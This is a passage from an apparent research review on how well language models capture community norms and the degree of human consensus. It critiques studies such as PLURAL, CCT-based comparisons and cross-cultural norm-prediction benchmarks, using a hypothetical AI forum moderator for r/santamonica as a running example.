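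The resulting dataset has 56,152 samples covering 16 questions in ten countries. The model receives a respondent's profile and a question, reasons about which characteristics might matter, compares the options and picks one. Training rewards it for choosing the respondent's actual answer in the right format. The reward does not depend on whether the model's reasoning is correct.

On new profiles from the same ten countries, a version of Qwen3-8B trained this way chose the right answer 48.6% of the time, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o (48.5%). The filter itself seems to help a little. A smaller model scored 44.3% before training, 46.5% after training on majority answers and 47.9% after training only on unanimous ones. However, the test profiles came from the filtered dataset, which excluded profiles whose members disagreed, where training on unanimous answers would be least useful.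 Accuracy was also much lower on questions that divided people more (the correlation between accuracy and the spread of answers was −.86).

For an AI moderator, DVMap's main weakness is that it needs a demographic profile. Reddit forums rarely have such information about their members.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the disagreement in their training data. PLURAL starts from a survey that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of age, sex and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about how things are or what respondents do in private. A language model turned each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. The reply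 that fits the respondent's values counts as the better one. This produced about 500,000 examples.

To check that the rewriting preserved people's values, they trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the synthetic examples, compared with 20% by chance. The rewriting therefore lost some information but kept most of the difference between countries.

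They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries, using a method that directly makes the preferred reply more likely than the other. Error against the GLOBE scores fell by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India, far more than it did from naming the country. For India only, they also compared training on invented personas with training on real survey respondents, using the same procedure and number of examples. The personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the real respondents by 18.1%.

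In a blind comparison, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan also tended to judge the trained model's answers more typical of their country's values than the original model's. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model was .66 overall, although the result for Brazil (.58) could be due to chance. The researchers chose questions on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions. Because participants judged typicality, the result is evidence of how people perceive their country, with the limits that Re3Culture exposed.

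The five trained models were also too similar to one another, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' actual GLOBE profiles. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone preserved 30%, which suggests that the training method is partly responsible for the loss. Moderators trained this way might each move towards their own forum's standard and still behave much alike.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating a synthetic persona as a measured population, or a change in a model's answers as proof that the new answers are faithful. If a model becomes stricter when a prompt mentions r/santamonica, it has responded to the name, but its developer still needs judgments from the subreddit's members to find out whether the stricter answers are right. Only 29 of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed specified both how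 a model should handle disagreement and a measured group of people to judge it against.

### Which questions to ask

Survey answers have their own weakness, because people apply their values differently in different situations. Yao and colleagues checked whether Re3Culture participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which values they put first in concrete cases. For pairs of values, the answers predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights, but gave self-direction much more weight than conformity on personal life choices. This is a problem for both DVMap and PLURAL, which learn from general survey questions. A developer would probably do better to ask r/santamonica's members about actual comments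 than about how much they value respect.

Asking members which of two replies they prefer, as developers commonly do, may not reveal their values either. In Prism conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of users' explanations for their preferences mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Users also did not mention values steadily more often as the two replies' values grew further apart. A model trained on such choices could learn to write useful removal notices without learning what the forum's members find disrespectful.

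Re3Culture therefore asks people for their reasons. Participants choose a situation they consider realistic and important in their culture, rank the values relevant to it, and then write a response. The rankings can distinguish people who give the same answer. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public order.

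Rankings like these would give a developer some of the reasons that a CCT survey leaves out, but they only loosely determine the response. An AI judge found 95.3% of the responses consistent with the writer's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the responses unchanged, the judge still found 84.5% of them consistent.

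## How closely language models match human consensus

A model can give the answer most members of r/santamonica would give and still be wrong about how many would agree. Suppose 60% of members find a joke disrespectful. If a model replies "disrespectful" every time a developer asks, it matches the majority, but a moderator relying on it would treat a contested case as settled. A test of how well a model matches a community therefore has to check both its answer and the level of agreement it implies.

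### Applying CCT to models' answers

Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor check both in *Carefully Considering Culture*, which applies CCT to the World Values Survey in ten countries. They label five countries with little ethnic diversity "single-culture" (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five with more "multi-culture" (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten language models answered 146 survey questions on behalf of each country, and each model received every question in six wordings. A typical wording begins "How would someone from Japan answer the following question?" This produced 60 rows of answers per country, which the analysis treats as 60 respondents.

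The questions cover 12 subjects. For every country and subject, Pothugunta and Lalor ran CCT once on people's answers and once on the models' answers, then compared the results in two ways:

- The match rate, which they call consensus consistency, is the share of questions on which people and models have the same consensus answer. To find a consensus answer, they average the responses, giving more weight to more competent respondents, and round to the nearest option.
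- The variance difference compares how united the two groups are. It takes the share of the agreement table that CCT's first factor accounts for among the models and subtracts the same share among people. If the shares were 70% for models and 55% for people, the difference would be +.15, meaning that the models agreed with one another more closely than people did.

| Subject | Match rate, multi-culture | Match rate, single-culture | Variance difference, multi-culture | Variance difference, single-culture |
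|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | .80 | .88 | +.228 | +.121 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | .80 | +.167 | +.176 |
| Science and technology | .36 | .48 | +.202 | +.150 |
| Economic values | .28 | .32 | +.139 | +.082 |
| Happiness and well-being | .44 | .36 | −.031 | −.305 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did in 18 of 24 averages, which covered 12 subjects in two groups of countries. On corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but with more agreement. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation and also find it for religious values. On science and technology, the models again agreed more than people did, but more than half of their consensus answers differed from the human ones. A developer who saw only the models' answers could not tell whether their consensus matched the human one. On happiness in single-culture countries, the models gave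 scattered answers where people largely agreed.

The match rate favours subjects whose questions have fewer answer options. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. If people's consensus on a four-point scale is 2.6 and the models' is 3.4, both round to 3 and count as a match, although they are more than a quarter of the scale apart. On a ten-point scale, 7.4 and 7.6 round to different numbers and count as a miss. This may explain some of the contrast between corruption and science. The paper also lists only five questions on corruption. If those are all of them, each match rate is based on 25 comparisons, and the gap between .80 and .88 is two comparisons.

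The happiness result has a different problem, because the questions under that heading are about household circumstances rather than beliefs people learn from each other. They ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter in the past year, or felt unsafe at home. People in Germany or the Netherlands probably agreed because most of them had experienced none of these hardships. The models' failure to predict the survey answers is therefore weak evidence about whether they can learn a shared belief.

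### Sixty rows are not sixty people

The design raises a more serious doubt about consensus inflation itself. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. A model then gives much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the 60 rows differ only by model and by wording. Five of the ten models, supplying half of the rows, also belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. CCT assumes that respondents answer independently, but these rows are far from independent.

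Most of the prompts ask how someone from the country would answer, which invites the model to estimate the typical answer. Only one of the six wordings tells the model that it is a citizen filling in the survey. If sixty well-informed anthropologists estimated what a typical Peruvian thinks about corruption, they would agree with one another more than Peruvians do. Agreement between models would likewise be somewhat inflated even if every model had perfect knowledge. A fairer test would ask models what percentage of people would choose each option.

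The inflated agreement still matters for anyone who uses models as stand-ins for people, as CAReDiO does with its simulated panels. A developer who polled sixty such rows to measure agreement among r/santamonica's members would probably overestimate it.

In their calculation, Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign of each respondent's loading on the first factor, which could hide disagreement among people. Someone who consistently gives the opposite of the majority's answers therefore counts as highly competent, and their answers pull the consensus towards the middle. In the Senate votes that Mueller and Veinott analysed, negative loadings were the main evidence of two camps.

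Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed people and models together to see how well each model would do as a member of the community. People had the highest competence on happiness, migration, political participation, social trust and social values, while some models scored higher than the average person on other subjects. Because competence measures agreement with the majority, a model that predicts the typical answer has an advantage over a person giving their own opinion.

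The models are also old by now. They include GPT-4o and several models that a university can run on its own computers, but none of the frontier models of 2026. Larger models tended to show more consensus relative to people, and the smallest often showed none at all. Newer models might therefore exaggerate consensus more, though ten models are too few to establish a trend.

Of 24 differences between single-culture and multi-culture countries, only the variance difference for happiness remains significant at the usual 5% level after correction for the number of tests. With five countries in each group, only a very large difference could have reached significance. Even the happiness result may have nothing to do with ethnic diversity, because the groups also differ in wealth, which strongly affects whether people go without food.

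### Predicting the average

Other researchers have found that models can predict everyday norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating of every scenario, and the researchers measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from those averages.

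GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants had larger average errors. Because participants could only choose whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still more accurate than those of 553 participants. The rounded estimates from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were more accurate than those of 96.0% to 98.7% of participants.

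This comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own ratings. Participants rated kissing at the movies 4.57 on average. Someone who knows that many people dislike it but sees no harm in it might answer 9 and be counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is. That is plausible for reading in church but less so for kissing, where people may know the standard and reject it.

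The same four researchers addressed most of this objection in a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. This time, 320 people did the same task as the models, estimating what Americans think of the 555 scenarios. The six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked to estimate an average.

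Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2025 study, correlations between two models' errors ranged from .29 to .60. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. In the follow-up, averaging several models' estimates improved accuracy very little, but averaging people's estimates improved it dramatically because individuals err in different directions. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best. A developer who already has a good model would therefore gain more from asking some of r/santamonica's members than from adding a second model.

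### Ninety societies

The American results don't carry over well to other countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, which participants rated from −2.5 to 2.5.

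Within a society, the models were good at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Their estimates correlated with the survey averages at .83 to .87, depending on the model. They were much worse at predicting how societies differ. For a given scenario, the correlation across societies averaged only .23 to .33, and the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. Chance error in the survey explains little of the low correlation, since correcting for it raised the figures only to .26 to .40.

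These results are compatible because societies have a lot of norms in common. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost anywhere. A model that gave every country the same worldwide averages would do fairly well within each country without capturing any of the differences between them. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned r/santamonica's own standards would therefore have to test it on comments that forums disagree about.

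Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individuals and found that the US result, in which models did better than nearly every human, did not hold in every society. Averaged across societies, the models were closer to a society's average ratings than 46% to 82% of its own respondents were, depending on the model. But each model had at least one society where it beat fewer than a fifth of respondents (only 2% for GPT-5.4) and another where it beat more than nine in ten.

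Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. The models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. This would be a problem for moderation, because many of a forum's norms are too ordinary for anyone to write down. Asking in the local language instead of English helped modestly, but every model still underestimated the differences between societies.

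The survey itself has a weakness, because its participants were volunteers and on average 70% of them were students. This probably doesn't explain the result. Students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and when GPT-5 estimated students' ratings specifically, its correlation across societies barely changed (.30 instead of .28). *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar problem with broader values, as models' profiles of different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a recent study also found that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

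### Why a good average can hide disagreement

Even a perfect estimate of a community's average rating may reveal little about how much its members agree. Suppose the members of two forums rate a joke from 1 (fine) to 9 (disrespectful). In one forum everybody answers 5. In the other, half the members answer 1 and half answer 9. The average is 5 in both, so a model that estimates 5 would get full marks for both on Strimling and colleagues' test, even though members agree that the joke is borderline only in the first forum.

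Near the ends of a scale, the average limits how much people can disagree. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, an average of 1.5 is possible even if a fifth of people choose the lowest option, but an average of 2.3 is possible only if at most 4% do. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models spread their estimates for different scenarios too widely, by between 33% and 58%. Where that pushes a mildly positive average towards the top of the scale, the estimate implies a near-unanimity that doesn't exist. The estimates can still correlate highly with people's averages, because correlation depends on the pattern of the estimates rather than their overall spread.

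The percentage of people who answer yes to a yes/no question shows both which answer the majority chose and how widely people agree, so a model that predicted this percentage exactly would get both right. But tests often check only whether the model picks the majority's answer, which treats a 57% majority the same as a 99% majority.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, measured agreement more directly. They used 4,407 statements that are supposed to be common sense, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people agreed with. They asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with statements from this set and whether they thought most others would. A statement scores higher when people are closer to unanimous and when they predict the majority more accurately. They then calculated the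 same score for 35 language models, treating a 90% probability of answering "yes" as a population in which 90% agree.

The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at .43. A model that gave every statement's true score would have reached about .87. This estimate comes from splitting the people into random halves, whose scores correlated at .60, and applying the standard correction for sample size. The correction is needed because each half contains only about a dozen ratings per statement, while the models' scores were compared with those of the full sample. The models therefore captured some of the variation in how much people agree, but much less than they could have.

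Many models also treated nearly every statement as common sense to either everybody or nobody. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on a single good answer. The GPT models fit this explanation, because the correlation fell from .33 for GPT-3.5 to .13 for the more capable GPT-4o. In other families, such as Falcon, however, larger models did better.

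A formula that combined all 35 models' scores explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, while the best single model explained 17%. Fitting the formula required human data, so a developer would still need human ratings before trusting a model's estimate of how divided people are.

On the simpler task of agreeing with the majority and predicting it, 25 of the 35 models did worse than the median person. This seems to contradict Strimling and colleagues' findings, but the tasks differ a lot. The models in the common-sense study first had to say whether they themselves agreed with each statement, and many of the statements were aphorisms that people disagree about. Many of the models were also older or smaller than those in the norms study.

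### How far the question decides the answer

All of these tests depend on a model's answers reflecting something fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

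Khan and colleagues also asked models to judge pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed considerably on some dimensions, especially long-term versus short-term outlook, when they had to give reasons before rating the letters. In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It produced a ranking of countries when it had to favour one side, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had that option. Similarly, an AI forum moderator that can only keep or remove comments may seem to have firm views on comments about which it has no preference.

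They then tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model is. This conclusion probably underrates the models, because the human data describe whole countries, and one real person's answers would also usually be further from a national average than two national averages are from each other.

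Developers may be able to infer little about a model's overall match with a culture from its success on a few subjects. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groupings resembled the full one little better than chance, both for human data and for models' answers. So a model that matches Greek opinion on corruption may not match it on religion, which fits the large differences between subjects that Pothugunta and Lalor found.

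Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such tests fundamentally invalid, and some later findings have been more stable. Eriksson and colleagues changed the wording of the question and the response scale for 30 scenarios, and all four models underestimated the differences between societies every time. Pothugunta and Lalor found that the subject of a question affected their results more than its wording did. One likely reason for the more stable findings is that both studies asked models about other people's answers, while Khan and colleagues' stability tests asked for the model's own preferences, which it may not have.

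How closely a model matches human answers depends on the kind of task as well as the wording. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) gave GPT-4o 72 questions with two possible answers and told it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model either picked an answer directly, reasoned before picking one, or addressed the question in an open-ended task such as writing an editorial or a social media post. The researchers then scored how similar its answers were to national survey results, with higher scores meaning greater similarity.

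| Country | Picks an option | Reasons first | Open-ended task | Open-ended answers with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .66 | .71 | .70 | 29% |
| China | .60 | .68 | .65 | 40% |
| Japan | .66 | .71 | .70 | 31% |
| India | .58 | .63 | .62 | 32% |

The differences in similarity are modest, and the margins of error overlap. The formats differ more in how often GPT-4o took a clear position, as the last column shows. Fewer than 5% of answers lacked one in the other two formats, but in open-ended tasks the model often declined to take a side. Bravansky and colleagues excluded answers without a clear position from the similarity scores. The scores for open-ended tasks therefore cover only 60% to 71% of answers, and these may well come from the easier questions.

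Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well an AI moderator would do, because a moderator has to read a discussion and explain its decisions, which is closer to the open-ended task. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests for covering isolated pieces of culture. They want tests to check, among other things, whether a model preserves the variety within a culture or reduces it to generalisations.

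Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) tests free-form answers by checking whether two responses to a social dilemma propose the same solution. The responses can come from two people, two models, or one of each. A developer could use this method to test whether several models agree with one another about a difficult comment more often than r/santamonica's members do.

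## Whether what is learned from one community carries over to another

Gürkan and Suchow expect CCT to improve AI systems' "generalizability". For an AI moderator that has learned what r/santamonica's members find disrespectful, the term could mean at least five things, and each needs a different test.

| What is new | What a test must keep out of training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Some of the comments | Predicting the same members' ratings of new comments |
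| Members | Some of the people | Predicting the ratings of people who join later |
| Tasks | A kind of task | Writing removal notices after training on survey answers |
| Languages | A language | Judging the forum's Spanish comments after training on English ones |
| Communities | Everyone in a community | Judging comments in a forum that supplied no data |

A model that handles new questions well in one community may still fail in another. It could predict the rating of every new joke on r/santamonica and still be a poor moderator for r/RoastMe, whose standard is nearly the opposite. A test within one community can't measure how well a belief carries over to another, because that depends on how similar the two communities are.

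Gürkan and Suchow tested only new questions, and elsewhere in their paper they use "generalizability" to mean accuracy on held-out items. That may be all they meant by it in their proposal.

A test on several communities also has to report a result for each one. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of people in one and 20% in the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would be badly wrong about both, yet it would predict the overall figure of 50% exactly.

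### New combinations of familiar groups

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested whether a model trained on some groups' views can predict those of overlapping groups. They used answers from 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions, and treated each group's most common answer as correct. They fine-tuned seven small models on 50 groups, defined either by one trait, such as being Malay, or by sex and one other trait. They then tested the models on 48 groups with new pairs of traits, such as Malays aged 25 to 34 or Chinese Buddhists.

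Average accuracy on the new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without this training. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to put a persona together from its parts, and that developers may not need data on every combination of traits.

A simpler explanation is possible, because a model could improve a lot by learning one typical Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the persona. The training and the test used the same 214 questions, and on 49 of them every group had the same most common answer. The trained models scored 63.9% on the groups they had trained on, barely more than on the new ones, which fits either explanation. Tan and colleagues compare the trained models with untrained ones and with OpenAI's models. A comparison with a rule that always gives the training groups' most common answer to each question would be more informative.

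The test groups also contained no new people. Every Malay aged 25 to 34 had already counted towards the answers for Malays and for people aged 25 to 34. A harder test would leave all Muslims out of the training data and then ask the model about Muslims. That would be closer to applying the model to a new forum, which is rarely just a combination of groups in its training data.

Most of the gain disappeared when the models had to explain their views in conversation. An AI judge decided whether their responses or GPT-4.1's better fitted the group's survey answer. Training raised the models' win rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average, and for several models the change could be due to chance.

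Before training, the models were better at imitating Chinese, younger, male and Christian personas. Training improved average accuracy for all 48 new groups, but not equally. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points for Malays aged 25 to 34 and by 15.5 points for Malays aged 55 to 64, whose accuracy had started lower.

Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gap between groups in accuracy but widened it in the size of errors. The second result depends on their measure of the gap, which is the difference between the worst and best groups' errors divided by the worst group's error. This ratio can grow simply because all the errors have shrunk. Averaged over the seven models, the largest error among groups defined by age and ethnicity fell from .313 to .215 of the answer scale, and the smallest fell from .232 to .145. The difference between them therefore fell from .081 to .070, even though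 the ratio rose from about 26% to 33%. Older Malays gained less than most, but the models did not become worse at representing them.

### From survey answers to judging insults

An AI moderator trained on survey answers would have to apply what it learned to a different task. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of transfer. The researchers defined ten cultures by language and region, and trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each on answers to the World Values Survey. Each version then judged whether texts were offensive. The test had 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, and the researchers scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the offensive texts and flags fewer harmless ones.

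When they started from a model already trained to follow instructions, average F1 fell from 30.0 to 28.0, and scores fell for six of the ten cultures. When they started from the raw model, average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Some of this improvement probably had nothing to do with culture, because the share of unusable answers also fell, from 20.1% to 14.7%.

If the training had taught each version about its own culture, the Korean version, for example, should have judged Korean texts best. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested this by dividing the score of each culture's own version by the best score any version achieved on that culture's texts, then averaging the results. An average of 1 would mean that no version ever did better than a culture's own. The instruction-following Llama model averaged .76, so versions trained on other cultures often did considerably better.

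High values of this measure are harder to interpret, because if training had made all ten versions identical, they would have tied on every test and averaged a perfect 1. Qwen2.5-7B's average of .92 is therefore weak evidence that its versions had learned distinct cultures.

Adding NormAd, a dataset of social situations and the norms that apply to them, raised the Llama average to .89 and its F1 to 40.9. This is plausible, since knowing how much people value family gives little indication of which insults they tolerate. But the improvement did not extend to the other models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose F1 scores each changed by less than one point.

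Training on the survey also reduced the instruction-following Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 45.4 to 42.8. Training on NormAd alone reduced it to 19.6, probably because the model became worse at following instructions. A developer who checked only the judgments of offensiveness would have missed this loss.

### Examples from another country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether data from one community helps with another. The dataset has about 3,200 statements about life in 13 Arab countries, each with three possible endings, one of them correct. One Algerian item is about what a mother prepares as a good omen after happy news. The researchers gave models 12 solved examples from one country, either in the prompt or through a short round of training, and tested them on all 13. With two of the models,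 they also tried examples from the United States and from two Indonesian provinces, including Papua.

| Model | No examples | Arab examples (average) | US examples | Papuan examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 69.9% | 55.0% | 65.6% | 71.2% |

With Arab examples in the prompt, Qwen improved by more than 17 points, but it improved about as much with American ones, so most of the gain probably came from seeing how to do the task rather than from knowledge of Arab culture. The largest gain from training also fits this explanation. Gemma-2-9B gained 22.8 points from training, but its score without examples was 34.6%, about what guessing among three options would achieve.

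Almheiri and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that cultural common sense carries over even from outside the Arab world. They point out that seven of the 12 American examples either do not conflict with Arab values or are not specific to the United States. Testing the model after 12 arithmetic questions in the same format would help to show whether it learned cultural common sense from the examples or only the question format.

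Their detailed results for Qwen give another reason to doubt that the examples conveyed local knowledge, because no country's own examples helped it more than those of every other country. A country's own examples tied for best in Egypt and Morocco, and were the least helpful of the 13 sets in Sudan and Yemen. Twelve examples are few, so much of the variation between countries could be due to chance.

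Examples from a related community can also make a model less accurate. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, became less accurate when prompted with examples, whichever Arab country they came from, and Egyptian examples lowered its accuracy by 25 points. Training it on the same examples hardly changed its average accuracy. An operator who prompted an AI moderator with another forum's decisions might make it worse in the same way, and would need ratings from the forum it moderates to find out.

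Neither the distance between two countries nor the similarity of their items would be much use for choosing which community to borrow from. The correlation between a model's gain and the distance between the countries' capitals averaged between −.25 and .13, depending on the model and test. The correlation between the gain and how similar the countries' items were averaged between −.27 and .33.

Developers can also train one system on several communities at once. In the PlurVA-LLM 2026 shared task, a competition in which teams work with the same data, teams had to build a single system that could make value judgments for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, compared fine-tuning separately for each country with fine-tuning jointly on all three. Joint training raised accuracy from 68.7% to 71.5% for Indonesia and from 83.4%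 to 89.0% for Sri Lanka, but lowered it from 78.8% to 78.5% for China.

The Sri Lankan comparison is a little unfair, because the jointly trained system received 85 extra questions adapted from a Sinhala knowledge test. Without them, it scored 87.3%, still a clear improvement. Sri Lanka had only 203 labelled questions of its own, compared with 790 for China, so a community with little data may benefit from sharing a model with larger ones. However, the training data came from all three countries, so the result does not show how well the system would do in a fourth. The researchers could have tested this by training on two countries and testing on the third.

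### The same community in another language

A shared belief belongs to a community, which may use several languages. If a member of r/santamonica insults somebody in Spanish, an AI system should apply the same standard of respect as it would to an insult in English on that forum. A developer can test whether it does by changing the language but not the community, and then the community but not the language. The system's judgment should stay the same in the first test and change in the second wherever the communities disagree.

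Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more "interdependent", emphasising relationships over the individual, and more "holistic", giving more weight to context than to analysing things separately. The researchers found the same pattern in ERNIE, a Chinese model. GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements with an interdependent message when asked in Chinese.

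Nothing in these comparisons indicated which community the model was serving, so the language was a reasonable clue. Someone who writes in Chinese probably lives in China, although Singaporeans write in Chinese too. The PlurVA-LLM data have a related problem, because the Sri Lankan questions are all in Sinhala, but Kotalawala and Jayatilleke prompt the model to consider the country's Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities as well as the Sinhalese. Many Tamils, Muslims and Burghers have a different first language.

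The shift matters more if it persists after a developer has named the community. In exploratory analyses, Lu and colleagues found that telling a model to take the role of a Chinese person could adjust its tendencies. This is encouraging, but the adjustment does not necessarily remove the effect of language. Not every such effect is a mistake, since bilingual people may also answer differently in their two languages.

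Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, challenge the finding and regard the tendencies as fragile. Their doubt is reasonable given how easily changes in presentation shifted models' answers in Khan and colleagues' tests. If the tendencies are stable, a moderator may apply different standards to English and Spanish comments in one forum. If they are fragile, the language of a request is an unreliable way to select a community's norms. In both cases, the developer should name the community and check the moderator's judgments in each language its members use.

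### A queue in an unfamiliar community

Suppose an AI system manages the waiting line at clinics in communities A and B, and its developer has surveyed both about queue-jumping. Nearly everyone in A objects when a person joins a friend near the front, while nearly everyone in B accepts it because the friend was keeping the place. Both would let a badly injured person go first. A clinic then opens in community C, where nobody has answered the survey, and a man joins his friend near the front. The system could follow whichever of A and B is more similar to C, act only on what A and B agree about, or ask people in C.

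A developer who follows the nearest community assumes that similarity on other questions carries over to this one, which can be wrong. In an invented example, communities A and B agree on 70 of 100 yes/no questions. Community C gives their shared answer to 68 of those 70, and on the other 30 it sides with A on 20 and with B on 10. C therefore matches A on 88 questions and B on 78, so A looks like an excellent guide. But the developer needs to choose between A and B only where they disagree, and there A matches C just two-thirds of the time.

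The developer would need some answers from C to calculate even this. Without them, the developer would have to judge similarity from something like geography, which was a poor guide in the Arab study. The Re3Culture data from four Asian countries are also discouraging, because Yao and colleagues found that a random subset of a country's own participants represented its values better than participants from another country did.

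Using only the overlap between A and B is more cautious. In the example, it gives the right answer for C on 68 of the 70 questions it covers, or 97%. It assumes that whatever A and B share is common to other communities too. If A and B are neighbours with the same religion, their agreement is weaker evidence about C, much as two matching answers count for less in CCT when one person copied the other. (Finding statements that several groups accept is a separate problem, because it requires answers from all of them.)

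The overlap also does not determine how to treat the man in the queue, and the system cannot avoid the question by doing nothing, because letting him stay in effect applies B's norm.

A developer who asks people in C assumes that they can be reached in time, that those who reply resemble the rest, and that C's members largely agree. If all three hold, a few people may be enough. Suppose 85% of C's members accept keeping a place for a friend. A majority of nine randomly chosen members will accept it more than 99% of the time. If only 60% of C's members accept it, a majority of nine will do so 73% of the time, which is still slightly better than following A. But with a split that close, C is unlikely to have a shared belief.

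Who replies can matter as much as how many people reply. In the Re3Culture data, the average difference in values between demographic groups within a country was .306, close to the .354 between countries. For example, nine young men at the clinic's entrance might give a confident answer that most of C would reject.

Asking C's members all 100 questions would be slow, so a sensible developer would combine the last two policies. The system could start with the answers that A and B share, while the developer asks C's members about the 30 questions on which A and B differ. The developer should also ask about a sample of the other 70, because C rejects the shared answer to two of them and the developer could not tell which two from A's and B's data.

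## Whether a decision can be attributed to a shared belief

Suppose the AI moderator removes a joke about a waiter from r/santamonica and tells the person who posted it that members of the forum find jokes about people's jobs disrespectful. Gürkan and Suchow expect attributions like this to make AI systems more transparent. A reader could take the notice to mean any of three things:

- The belief justifies the decision. Members do hold this view, and it counts in favour of removing the joke.
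- The belief caused the decision. Without it, the moderator would have left the joke up.
- The belief came from this community. The moderator learned it from r/santamonica's members and not from, say, general writing about manners.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A moderator that reacts to a single word may make a decision that the belief justifies but did not cause. If a developer guessed what the members think and wrote the guess into the prompt, the guess caused the decision but did not come from the community. The claims about cause and origin are factual, so researchers can test them, but whether agreement justifies anything is an ethical question for a later section.

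The difference matters to someone who wants to appeal the removal. If the belief caused it, they could argue that the joke wasn't about the waiter's job, or try to change the members' minds. Neither would help if the moderator had only reacted to a word.

### Changing the belief

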